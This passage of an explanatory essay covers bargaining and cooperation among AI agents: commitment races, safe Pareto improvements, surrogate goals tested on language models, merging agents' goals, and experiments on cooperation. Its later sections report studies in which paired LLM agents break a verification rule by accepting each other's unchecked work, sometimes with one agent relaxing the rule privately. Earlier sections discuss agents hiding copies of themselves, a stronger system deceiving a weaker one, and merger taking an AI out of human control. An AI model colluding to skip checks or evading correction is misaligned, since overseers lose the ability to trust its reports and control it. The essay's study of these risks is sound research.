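*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents could therefore rush to bind themselves as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. If A has committed to 7, such an agent takes the remaining 3, even if A acted out of malice. A person might refuse out of anger, and a rival would have to allow for that. An agent that would never refuse out of anger gives rivals a reason to commit against it, so it has a reason to commit before they do. But the earlier it commits, the less it knows about what the others want and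 what they have already done.

Kokotajlo introduced these as strong claims, weakly held, and later added that they had stood the test of time. Very intelligent agents would not necessarily escape the trap just because they could see it. In the example above, both agents can calculate the risk exactly and still commit to 7. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this proposal, and now claims only that it might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster.

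### Demands that depend on the other side

Agent A could make its commitment revocable, demanding 6 but backing down if B has committed to an incompatible demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that A might refuse to do this because if B can see that A will back down, B can exploit A by demanding more.

A could instead make greedy demands unprofitable. If B demands 7, A might accept the remaining 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise refuse. B then expects 4.9, less than the 5 it would get from an even split. This works if B knows A's policy in advance and both regard an even split as fair. If B did more of the work and sincerely believes it deserves 7, it may demand 7 anyway, and the deal will then fail 30 percent of the time.

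More ambitiously, A could respond to the reasoning behind B's demand. It might accept 3 if B demanded 7 under a general rule about contributions, but refuse if B demanded 7 because it expected A to give in. B would then gain nothing by committing early. The Center treats such commitments as speculative. A would have to verify how B reached its decision, which is harder than reading the demand, and B would have to know about A's policy before making its own commitment.

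### Making disagreement less destructive

Agents that can't agree on how to divide something may still be able to agree on how to make their conflict less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a delegate, who either demands the desert or holds back.

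| | B demands | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both countries have armies, so if both demand the desert, they go to war. Neither would disarm alone, because the other could then invade. But they could agree on new instructions for their delegates.

1. Each country forbids its delegate to use the army, on condition that the other country does the same.
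2. Each tells its delegate to treat a clash of demands as a loss of 3, as if it were a war.
3. The delegates now face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands.
4. If both demand the desert, no war follows, and each country really gets 1 instead of −3.

In one equilibrium of the original game, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. Each country's average payoff is 0.75, and the new instructions raise it to 1. The countries don't have to know these odds or agree on who should get the desert, because the change never leaves either country worse off.

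Agents that could bind themselves might agree to honour the outcome of a simulated war. The Center mentions single combat as a precedent, but nothing forced the losing side to accept the result, just as nothing in Fearon's model stops the loser of a lottery from going to war.

Oesterheld and Conitzer must assume that the delegates ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. A delegate that grew bolder because it knew no army was involved would violate the second assumption.

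The principals are also tempted to cheat. Suppose A and B, dividing their 10, agree to get 4 each if their demands clash. A then gets at least 4 by demanding 7 but only 3 by demanding 3, so it would always demand 7. B will therefore want proof that A's demand is no higher than it would have been if B had refused the arrangement. To check this, B has to know what A would have done in a situation that never occurred.

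*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate after their demands clash. It gives conditions under which each agent would choose such a program for its own benefit, and no agent would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. If two agents dividing 10 had each demanded 7, each would then get at least 3 instead of nothing. The conditions are strict, however. The agents have to commit independently and verify exactly how the other would have responded to different commitments. Each must also expect that agents who refuse to renegotiate won't bargain harder against those who are willing. The Center considers it an open question how far the result depends on these conditions.

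Side payments make safe improvements possible in more games. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the game of Chicken, in which each player dares or swerves. If both dare, each loses 9. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. The players could write their choices on paper and commit to a peaceful outcome worth 6 in total, whatever they wrote. If both wrote "dare", they would pay 24 to an outside investor, leaving each with the same −9 as before. Their incentives don't change, but they can sell the investor the right to this payment in advance. If each dares one time in six, that right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, which the players share. The investor must have no way to influence the game, since it profits when both dare.

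Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of safe improvement on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments between players made safe improvements more common and more valuable, but also harder to choose among, because players could disagree about who should pay whom. Bargaining over which safe improvement to adopt can therefore fail too, although the players are then no worse off than if they had never considered one.

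### Redirecting threats

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to Baumann (2017) in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could give his AI agent the extra goal of stopping Alice from burning $100, and have it care about this as much as about stopping the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refused and she burned it, Bob would lose nothing.

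Unlike a commitment never to give in, this doesn't harm Alice, so she has no reason to rush to commit before Bob does. But she has to believe that the agent cares about burnt money. She also needs a reason to switch, because if the agent treats both threats alike, she may as well threaten the advertisements. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly more willing to yield to the harmless threat, or less willing to yield to the harmful one.

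To see whether language models could adopt such a goal, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old. Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Two other methods made the models respond to both threats in nearly the same way: fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on suitable examples, and splitting the task into three queries that detected a money-burning threat, rewrote it as an ordinary one and answered the rewritten version. The three-query method had the smallest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

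The experiments tested only the targets of threats, so they don't show whether a threatener would believe the agent and switch to threatening its surrogate goal. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones until the researchers instructed them not to. An agent that does this would invite threats with or without a surrogate goal.

### Fewer failures, or worse ones?

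AI agents with reliable enforcement would probably have fewer bargaining failures than people, but the failures that remained could be much worse. Proof and enforcement would prevent many of the breakdowns that bluffing and mistrust cause among people. In routine trade, market prices and even splits also give agents obvious terms to agree on, and a lost sale does little harm. The agents in the CoopEval experiments had to choose among rival contracts and still achieved most of the gains from cooperation, but three of the four games were symmetric, which made a fair contract easy to recognise.

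The greater danger is in large, unfamiliar disputes where the parties share no standard of fairness. People take rigid positions in such disputes too, but they can usually back down. A union leader who has sworn never to accept less than 7 may settle for 6 after a long strike. An agent that has committed itself irrevocably can't back down, whatever it learns later.

If people failed in 20 percent of negotiations and lost a fifth of the value each time, they would lose 4 percent overall. Agents that lost everything whenever they failed would do worse if they failed in more than 4 percent of negotiations. Nobody has measured how often AI agents actually fail or how much they lose when they do. A single failure between agents that controlled weapons could outweigh any number of successful trades.

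Safe Pareto improvements could make these failures less harmful, provided that agents keep the option of using them. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to adopt them by default, but worries that a hasty commitment or a well-meant rule could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI agent to change its values without human approval. If the agent then faced a threat when no human was available to approve a change, it could not adopt a surrogate goal.

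## Could AI agents merge their goals instead of trading?

Contracts, mediators and safe Pareto improvements all leave A and B as separate agents with separate goals, so they have to bargain over each new deal and guard against cheating. They could instead merge, replacing themselves with one successor that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this possibility in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list about advanced AI.

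### The comparison with companies

Dai starts with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because neither knows what the other would accept. For example, a supplier may lose a sale by overestimating what a manufacturer would pay for a part, whereas a merged company would make the part without negotiating a price.

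But a merged company has higher agency costs, which are the losses from managers and workers pursuing their own interests, plus the expense of watching them. For example, a division head might exaggerate the division's costs to get a bigger budget. Agency costs recur every year and tend to grow faster than the company, which limits how large companies can get.

Dai argued that AI agents could avoid this. A and B would build a third agent that maximises a weighted average of their goals, then give it all their information and property. They would have to check it only once, while building it. If trading used 10 units of their resources a year, and building and checking a successor used 50, the merger would break even after five years. Dai tentatively concluded that any society of AI agents might voluntarily merge into one.

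He returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), partly in answer to the economist Robin Hanson's argument that shared laws could protect people. A sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019), describes a simpler way to save the same costs. One AI could run a much larger part of the economy through copies of itself, which could share a loyalty to one person even if they had no explicit goals of their own. *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines copies of Google's chief executive replacing all 30,000 of its middle managers. (Millidge's point about rulers and their tax collectors is similar.)

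Shared goals would not remove every obstacle to working together. In the comments on Dai's sequel, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that his difficulty in large companies had been understanding a huge, complicated plan, not disagreeing with it. He later accepted that conflicts of interest were probably the bigger problem. He also pointed out that merging removes a useful test of efficiency, because an inefficient division no longer loses business to a rival. Dai replied that each division could keep separate accounts and close if it lost money, but this would help less if the division were the only supplier of something the others needed.

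Two agents with identical goals can also fail to coordinate. Suppose that A and B each get 2 if they both adopt a new technical standard, 1 if they both keep the old one, and 0 if they choose differently. If each expects the other to keep the old standard, both keep it and get 1 instead of 2. A single successor would avoid this problem because it would make both choices together. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) formally studies when two agents that share a utility function can count as one collective agent.

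### Combining goals when beliefs are shared

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent that has one picks whatever gives the highest number on average. A joint policy for A and B specifies what their successor would do in every situation. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. If A and B have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of

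w<sub>A</sub>U<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>U<sub>B</sub>,

where U<sub>A</sub> and U<sub>B</sub> are their utility functions, and w<sub>A</sub> and w<sub>B</sub> are fixed weights that add up to 1. (These are unrelated to the weights of a neural network.)

The reason is visible on a graph where each policy is a point, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The successor could choose between any two policies at random, so the points fill a region with no dents in its edge. At any Pareto-optimal point, a straight line can therefore touch the edge with the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives the ratio of the two weights, and with those weights, no policy has a higher weighted sum than the one at that point.

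The result builds on a theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955). Harsanyi considered an observer who ranks outcomes for a whole society. If the observer and all the individuals follow the standard rules for choosing under risk, and the observer respects every unanimous preference, then the observer's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. Harsanyi took this as a new foundation for utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) discuss Amartya Sen's objection that the theorem has little relevance to social ethics. Merging agents can ignore this dispute because they need weights that both will accept, whether or not those weights are morally right.

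Once the agents have agreed on weights, they no longer need side payments. In an earlier example, B had to pay A to give up a gain of 1 so that B could get 10. A successor with equal weights would make that choice without payment, and would do the same for A if the positions were reversed. Over one decision of each kind, A and B would get 10 each instead of 1 each.

Merging could also solve Fearon's problem of the rising rival. If A and B merge now on terms that give each half of the prize, A will no longer be a separate agent that could grow stronger and demand more next year.

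They still have to bargain over the weights. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a policy that ignores B completely is also Pareto-optimal. Neither agent will accept less than it could get alone. In the contest over a prize of 20, A needs at least 17 and B at least 1, which leaves 2 to bargain over. Each has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without a merger. Utility functions also have no common unit. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten would not change A's own choices, but it would make A's goals count for ten times as much in the sum.

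Some goals are hard to combine, whatever weights they are given. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai imagines one agent that gets 1 if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another that values staples in the same way. Suppose a merged successor could achieve the paperclip goal with probability 0.9 or the staple goal with probability 0.8. With equal weights, it would put everything into paperclips, so the staple agent would refuse to merge. If the weight on staples rose above 9/17, it would put everything into staples, and the paperclip agent would refuse.

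A coin toss between the two goals would give the agents success rates of 0.45 and 0.40, and both might prefer that to a war. But a successor that maximises a weighted sum has no reason to toss a coin. At a weight of exactly 9/17, it is indifferent between paperclips, staples and the toss, and if it learns that one goal is slightly easier than it thought, it will pursue that goal. A and B would therefore have to build a successor that tosses the coin and sticks to the result even when it could get a higher sum by switching. Dai concluded that two agents that are rational by the usual definition might agree to merge only if the merged agent is not rational by that definition.

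### When the agents disagree about facts

Dai gives another example, in which different beliefs prevent a merger. A and B find a locked safe, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each agent values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90 percent sure that it knows the combination, but the combinations differ. Alone, each would expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying, which is more than 2, so it would try. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and keep the money. Both agents would foresee this and refuse to merge.

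Critch considered two people, companies or states that build a machine to act for both of them. He hoped that nations might share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. He worked out that such a successor should judge A's prospects by A's beliefs and B's prospects by B's, rather than average their beliefs. In Dai's example, it could try both combinations and give the contents to the agent whose guess worked. Each agent would then expect 2.7 again.

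The machine should also change the weights as evidence comes in. After observing o, it should maximise

w<sub>A</sub>P<sub>A</sub>(o)E<sub>A</sub>[U<sub>A</sub>] + w<sub>B</sub>P<sub>B</sub>(o)E<sub>B</sub>[U<sub>B</sub>].

Here P<sub>A</sub>(o) is the probability that A's original beliefs assigned to those observations, given the machine's own actions. E<sub>A</sub>[U<sub>A</sub>] is what A would expect to get after updating on the same observations. The terms for B are defined the same way.

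Suppose the weights start equal, and an event happens that A had given a probability of 0.8 and B had given 0.4. Multiplying each agent's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for B. Scaled to add up to 1, the new weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the event had not happened, the products would have been 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for B.

| | A's weight | B's weight |
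|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **If the event happens** | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **If it does not** | 1/4 | 3/4 |

This works like a bet that both agents expect to win. A expects its weight to average 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or about 0.58. B expects its weight to average 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 3/4, which is also about 0.58.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example of what the agents would lose if the weights stayed fixed. A robot has to divide a cake between two people, who value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, the other is 90 percent sure it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. Always splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

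A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. With equal weights, giving the cake to one person is worth 15 and splitting it is worth 20, so the robot always splits it. If the weights are unequal enough that it gives one person the whole cake, the same person gets it whatever the colour. Under Critch's rule with equal starting weights, a red cake raises the weight of the person who expected red to 0.9. Giving that person the whole cake is then worth 27, while splitting it is still worth 20.

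Critch proved that any policy that doesn't shift weight toward the better predictor leaves unmade some bet that both agents would have wanted. He did not assume that better predictors deserve more. If the agents have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and the weights never change, which is Harsanyi's case. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) presented a later version of the result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

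The weights can shift drastically. If five independent events each favoured A by two to one, A's weight would be 32 times B's, and B would have about 3 percent of the total. B's goals would then have almost no influence on the successor's decisions because B had predicted badly, which has no bearing on whether its goals are good.

The theorem also assumes that A and B know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch says this is unrealistic when B has seen things that A has not, since A should then treat B's beliefs as evidence. A might give up some weight in return for B's information. AI agents that could share all their data might have fewer disagreements to bet on, but each might misreport its beliefs or goals to get better terms.

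Such a bet works only if both agents give up their freedom to leave before they learn who lost. Once B's weight has dropped to 1/3, B would like to return to equal weights. If B still controlled its own property, it could threaten to withdraw that property. A would expect this and refuse the bet, so both would miss the gain they had expected. Critch and Russell note that such contracts could make negotiations more successful only if both parties keep to them after learning who won.

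A complete merger solves this because B no longer exists separately and so can't withdraw. But if B worked for a company, the company would still exist and might go to court or switch off the successor's computers. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case in which principals keep some control over the machine.

### Building the successor together

The agents have to make sure that neither of them secretly builds the successor to favour itself. A joint construction could go like this:

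1. A and B agree on the successor's design, including the weights and how they will change.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. Each checks that it follows the agreed design.
4. They transfer their property to it gradually.
5. Both original agents shut down.

Dai thought that checking a new agent during construction would be much easier than proving what code an existing agent is running. The work on backdoors partly supports him, because A and B could use the proof of honest training that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed. But the proof would show only how they had trained the successor, and they would still have to predict what goals that training would give it.

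If neither agent could predict this well, the successor might serve neither of them, and merging could be worse than war. In the contest over a prize of 20, war is worth 18 to A and B together. A merger that preserved the whole prize but had a 10 percent chance of failing completely would also be worth 18. If the risk of failure were any higher, no choice of weights could make both agents prefer merging to fighting.

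Transferring property gradually limits what an agent can gain by cheating. If A and B each own 100 units and take turns handing 1 to the successor, an agent that stops early is ahead by no more than 1. This works for money but not for a single decisive weapon. Shutting down is also risky, because an agent that waits for the other to go first might then seize control. Either agent could have left a copy of itself on a computer that the other doesn't know about, although the copy would be less dangerous once the successor held most of the property.

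Agents that can rewrite themselves might not need a successor. Dai suggested that each member of a group could adopt the same combined goal while a trusted third party checked the changes. Groups could then merge with other groups until only two were left, but there would be no third party to supervise the last merger.

Gatlen doubts that unequal AI agents could merge their goals by building a successor together. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress in which an American and a Chinese AI system jointly build one with a mixture of their values. A few months' lead could make one system far more capable than the other, and the weaker one might then be unable to tell whether the stronger was deceiving it. Careful checking would also take time, during which people could become suspicious or somebody could build a better system.

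Gatlen suggests that the American and Chinese systems might prefer to draw lots. Suppose open conflict had a 50 percent chance of destroying both, a 40 percent chance of leaving the American system in control and a 10 percent chance of leaving the Chinese one in control. A lottery that gave the American system an 80 percent chance of winning and the Chinese one a 20 percent chance, with the loser deleted, would double both systems' chances of ending up in control. But as in Fearon's model, something would have to force the loser to accept the result, and Gatlen doubts that anything could.

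### Could real AI agents combine their goals?

Today's AI agents don't have a utility function that anyone could copy and combine with another agent's. Gatlen argues that a model's values are fused with its whole architecture. He intuitively estimates about a 90 percent chance that even the very advanced American system in the scenario would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values with over 99 percent accuracy.

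The agents might still be able to merge their goals without a formula. If they could find the parts of their networks that rank outcomes, they could train a successor on a weighted average of the two rankings. An agent whose goals were easy to isolate this way might also outcompete equally capable agents that could not merge. Nobody has shown that advanced networks contain such separable parts, or that a successor would adopt the average as its goal.

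Another approach combines agents without using utility functions. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats an agent as a set of probabilities for outcomes and assumes it prefers the outcomes it considers more likely. The combined agent's probabilities are a kind of weighted average of the members'. With only two outcomes, such a combination can never benefit every member. If A gives an outcome a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.6, the combined probability falls between the two, so the outcome A favours becomes less likely and A loses. With three or more outcomes, some combinations benefit every member.

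Averaging the parameters of two networks is simple, but it doesn't generally combine their goals. Suppose a tiny network has two internal units, one counting paperclips and the other counting staples. It multiplies the paperclip count by 3 and the staple count by 1, then adds the results. A second network does the same, but with the two units in the opposite order. Both networks value a paperclip three times as much as a staple. Averaging them parameter by parameter produces a network in which each unit counts half the paperclips and half the staples, and each multiplier is 2. This network values paperclips and staples equally, which neither original did. Averaging can work better for networks trained from the same starting point, but someone would still have to test what goals the averaged network had.

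Even if merging becomes possible, it may not arrive suddenly. Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, argues that AI agents' ability to coordinate will increase gradually and vary from one agent to another. People would then see power concentrating in fewer agents and could respond before the harm became extreme. He also expects that when AI systems take control of the world, they will coordinate only modestly better than humans do.

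The broken truces in Andon Labs' tests suggest that coordination was still unreliable this summer. But a gradual improvement in ability could have a sudden effect. A tiny increase in transparency had a sudden effect in simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, though nobody has shown that merging would work the same way.

### Merging and human correction

Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't.

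Suppose A's developer can retrain A or shut it down, but nobody can do either to B. If the developer kept this power over the merged successor, it could retrain the successor to serve A's goals alone, so B would refuse to merge. If the developer lost this power, the merger would take A out of human control, so a corrigible A should refuse. Dai thinks the same conflict arises between two AI systems that are corrigible in different ways, such as systems that obey different companies.

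If merging gave agents a large advantage, agents that people could correct might lose out to agents they couldn't. Dai therefore wants safety methods that preserve an AI system's ability to coordinate with others. This matters less if contracts work nearly as well as merging. In the CoopEval experiments, contracts alone achieved most of the possible gains, though enforcement was guaranteed. Merging would matter more for agents too powerful for anyone to hold to a contract, which are also the agents people would most need to be able to correct.

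Two corrigible agents could merge if their developers agreed on how to share control of the successor. The developers might require that both of them approve any change to its goals. They would also have to decide who could shut it down. If either developer could do so alone, each could threaten a shutdown whenever it wanted better terms. Requiring both to agree would prevent that threat, but the successor would keep running when only one developer thought it had become dangerous.

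## How have AI agents behaved when they could cooperate?

Code reading, binding contracts and mergers are mostly future possibilities for AI agents. The evidence of how agents have behaved comes from laboratory games and experiments and, this year, from incidents in which large numbers of agents found one another without anyone having planned it.

### People and learning programs in the same game

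*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with simple learning programs in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50 and the cooperator got 12, while two defectors got 25 each. Two cooperators each got R, which was 32, 40 or 48. The probability of another round, δ, was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, giving twelve versions of the game. If each player cooperates until the other defects, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when R ≥ 50 − 25δ. This condition holds in every version except the one with R = 32 and δ = 0.5.

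The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program has a table of estimates of how much each move will earn in the long run, given what both players did in the last round. With four possible last rounds and two moves, the table contains eight numbers. The program usually makes the move with the higher estimate, but sometimes moves at random to try things out. After each round it updates the estimate for the move it has just made:

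new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (payoff + δ × best estimate for the next round).

Kasberger and colleagues trained two programs against each other until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion rounds in total. They then recorded how often the pair cooperated over the next 1,000 rounds, and repeated this with 1,000 pairs for each version. They collected human data for four of the versions from 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, and took data for the other eight from earlier experiments.

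People cooperated more than the programs in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was largest when R was 40 and δ was 0.75, with people cooperating about 60 percent of the time and the programs 0.35 percent. The programs' cooperation rate never exceeded 60 percent, while people's reached 90 percent. People cooperated about 8 percent of the time even in the version where no threat of later punishment can make cooperation worthwhile.

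The result depends partly on how many random moves the programs make during training. When the researchers greatly increased that number, the programs cooperated 2 to 4 percentage points more than people in the two versions with the highest δ and an R of 40 or 48, but fell even further behind people in several of the others.

People mostly played tit for tat, or cooperated until the other player defected and then stopped. Some programs also played tit for tat, but many learned to cooperate only if both players had made the same move in the last round. Two programs using this rule can recover from a mistake. If one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. Other programs learned to cooperate only after a round in which both had defected, so two of them together cooperated exactly half the time. These strategies depended on the set-up, and some disappeared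 when programs trained against changing partners, but people still cooperated more than the programs.

Kasberger and colleagues point out that people arrive at the laboratory after a lifetime of learning to cooperate, and can guess what a partner intends. Q-learning starts from scratch. The comparison is therefore less informative about agents built on language models, which have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before their first game.

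Language models don't seem very willing to cooperate, at least when researchers tell them to maximise their own points. Most of the models in the CoopEval experiments nearly always defected in games that were played only once and had no contract or mediator. A substantial share of people usually cooperate in one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas, though that share tends to fall with experience. The instructions and payoffs differ too much between these experiments for an exact comparison, but the results don't support the idea that AI agents are more cooperative than people by default. Any advantage would have to come from the devices that agents can use, such as contracts and mediators.

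### Agreement in large groups

A group of agents can also act as one without any such device, because each agent copies the others. In a *Science Advances* study described by ScienceAlert, the computational social scientist Giordano De Marzo and colleagues tested this with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree or rewarded them for it.

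Most models tended to pick the more popular option. Suppose 60 percent of a group has chosen X. If each agent then has a 60 percent chance of picking X, the split stays about the same on average. If each has an 80 percent chance, the majority grows, which makes the next agent more likely to pick X, until the whole group has chosen it. De Marzo and colleagues call the strength of this tendency the majority force. They found that its value differed between models but that every model followed the same mathematical law, which also describes how the atoms in a magnet come to point the same way.

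Beyond a certain size, a group of agents choosing between two labels becomes exponentially unlikely to agree. The limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest tested. More capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups. All of these models are now old. Some of the limits exceed the 150 to 300 stable relationships a person can supposedly maintain, but maintaining relationships has little in common with choosing between two labels.

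This is conformity rather than cooperation, because no agent gave anything up or had a reason to act differently. Conformity would help two agents that both want the same technical standard. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a group of 100 conforming agents would drift towards cooperation if 60 cooperated at the start, and towards defection if only 40 did. A selfish agent could also exploit a cooperating group by defecting against everyone and collecting 3 every time, and the others would keep cooperating because the majority still did.

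De Marzo told ScienceAlert that his group later found populations of individually well-behaved agents that settled into stable, collectively misaligned states through conformity alone. Reversing the conditions that had caused the shift did not simply undo it.

### Pairs that approved each other's unchecked work

Much smaller groups of agents can gradually start breaking a rule together. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, designed a game for two agents in which the reward conflicts with a rule. Each agent does a task, such as checking code for bugs, and then accepts or rejects the other's result. Under the rule, an agent may accept only if it has seen the other's complete log, the record of everything the other did. But the agents can exchange only messages that are too short to contain the log, so an agent that follows the rule has to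 reject every time.

The agents earn a reward when a verdict matches the quality of the work. *PROVE* (2026), a paper on training agents not to collude in this game, reports that the partner's work is correct in 87 percent of episodes. An agent that accepts all work without looking at it is therefore right 87 percent of the time, while an agent that obeys the rule is told just as often that it was wrong. After each episode, the agents write private notes on what they have learned, so the lesson carries over to later episodes.

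*PROVE* reports that agents in Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiments began to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6 percent of runs across ten models. Some pairs openly agreed to do so. In other pairs, one agent privately relaxed the rule.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used the same game to test whether this behaviour outlasts its cause. In this version, each agent checks a Python function and earns 10 points for a correct verdict. The agents exchange two rounds of messages of up to 200 characters, while the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters. At first, GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite each played only with a copy of itself.

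For each model, Cahyono saved the history of 15 pairs of agents at the moment when both agents had accepted each other's work for the second time. Each pair then resumed play from that point several times, with one thing changed each time, so every pair could be compared with itself. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
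|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points for accepting | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One fresh agent, no reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One fresh agent, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Two fresh agents, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |
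| Two fresh agents, no reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion, though not to sustain it. One Gemini agent noted that strictness had led to failure and leniency to reward, added "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and accepted. GPT-6-Luna's drop from 83 to 56 percent may be due to chance, since only 8 of its 15 pairs colluded less after the notice.

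If the partner's work is correct 87 percent of the time, accepting it earns 8.7 points on average without the penalty, and rejecting it earns 1.3. With the penalty, accepting loses 1.3 points on average. Agents that kept accepting were losing points, so a wish for a higher score can't explain what they did at that stage. An audit message that named the violation worked much better than the penalty alone for GPT-6-Luna, but it had only a modest effect on DeepSeek, and the small drop for Gemini could be chance.

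### What happened when a partner left

Cahyono wiped one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a new agent of the same model. Without the reward, the new agent never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73 percent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that it had a new partner made no difference.

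This suggests that "collusion" may be the wrong word. The remaining agent seems to have decided that a summary was good enough evidence, and it acted on that even with a partner that didn't return the favour and had never agreed to anything. In Cahyono's sample, only five of the 15 Gemini pairs, four of the DeepSeek pairs and none of the GPT-6-Luna pairs made explicit agreements. Most pairs look more like two employees who separately stop following an unworkable rule than like a cartel. Their overseer is no better off, though, because neither agent is checking the other's work properly.

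While the reward continued, newcomers learned to accept as well. With a newcomer, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, even when neither agent had colluded before. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. Human cartels often broke up when new firms entered the market, but a new firm can profit by undercutting the cartel, whereas a newcomer in this game earns more by joining in.

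Only two of the changes reliably ended the collusion, and one of them was wiping both agents' memories and stopping the reward. Deleting only part of the memory usually failed, and which part mattered depended on the model. Deleting past messages stopped GPT-6-Luna from colluding completely, cut Gemini's collusion by about half, and had no effect on DeepSeek.

The other remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The agents that had been colluding read the logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Agents with no history of collusion never accepted it. So the habit of accepting summaries had not made the colluding agents careless in general. Cahyono considers accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, and thinks the problem is that the habit persists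 after the reward is gone.

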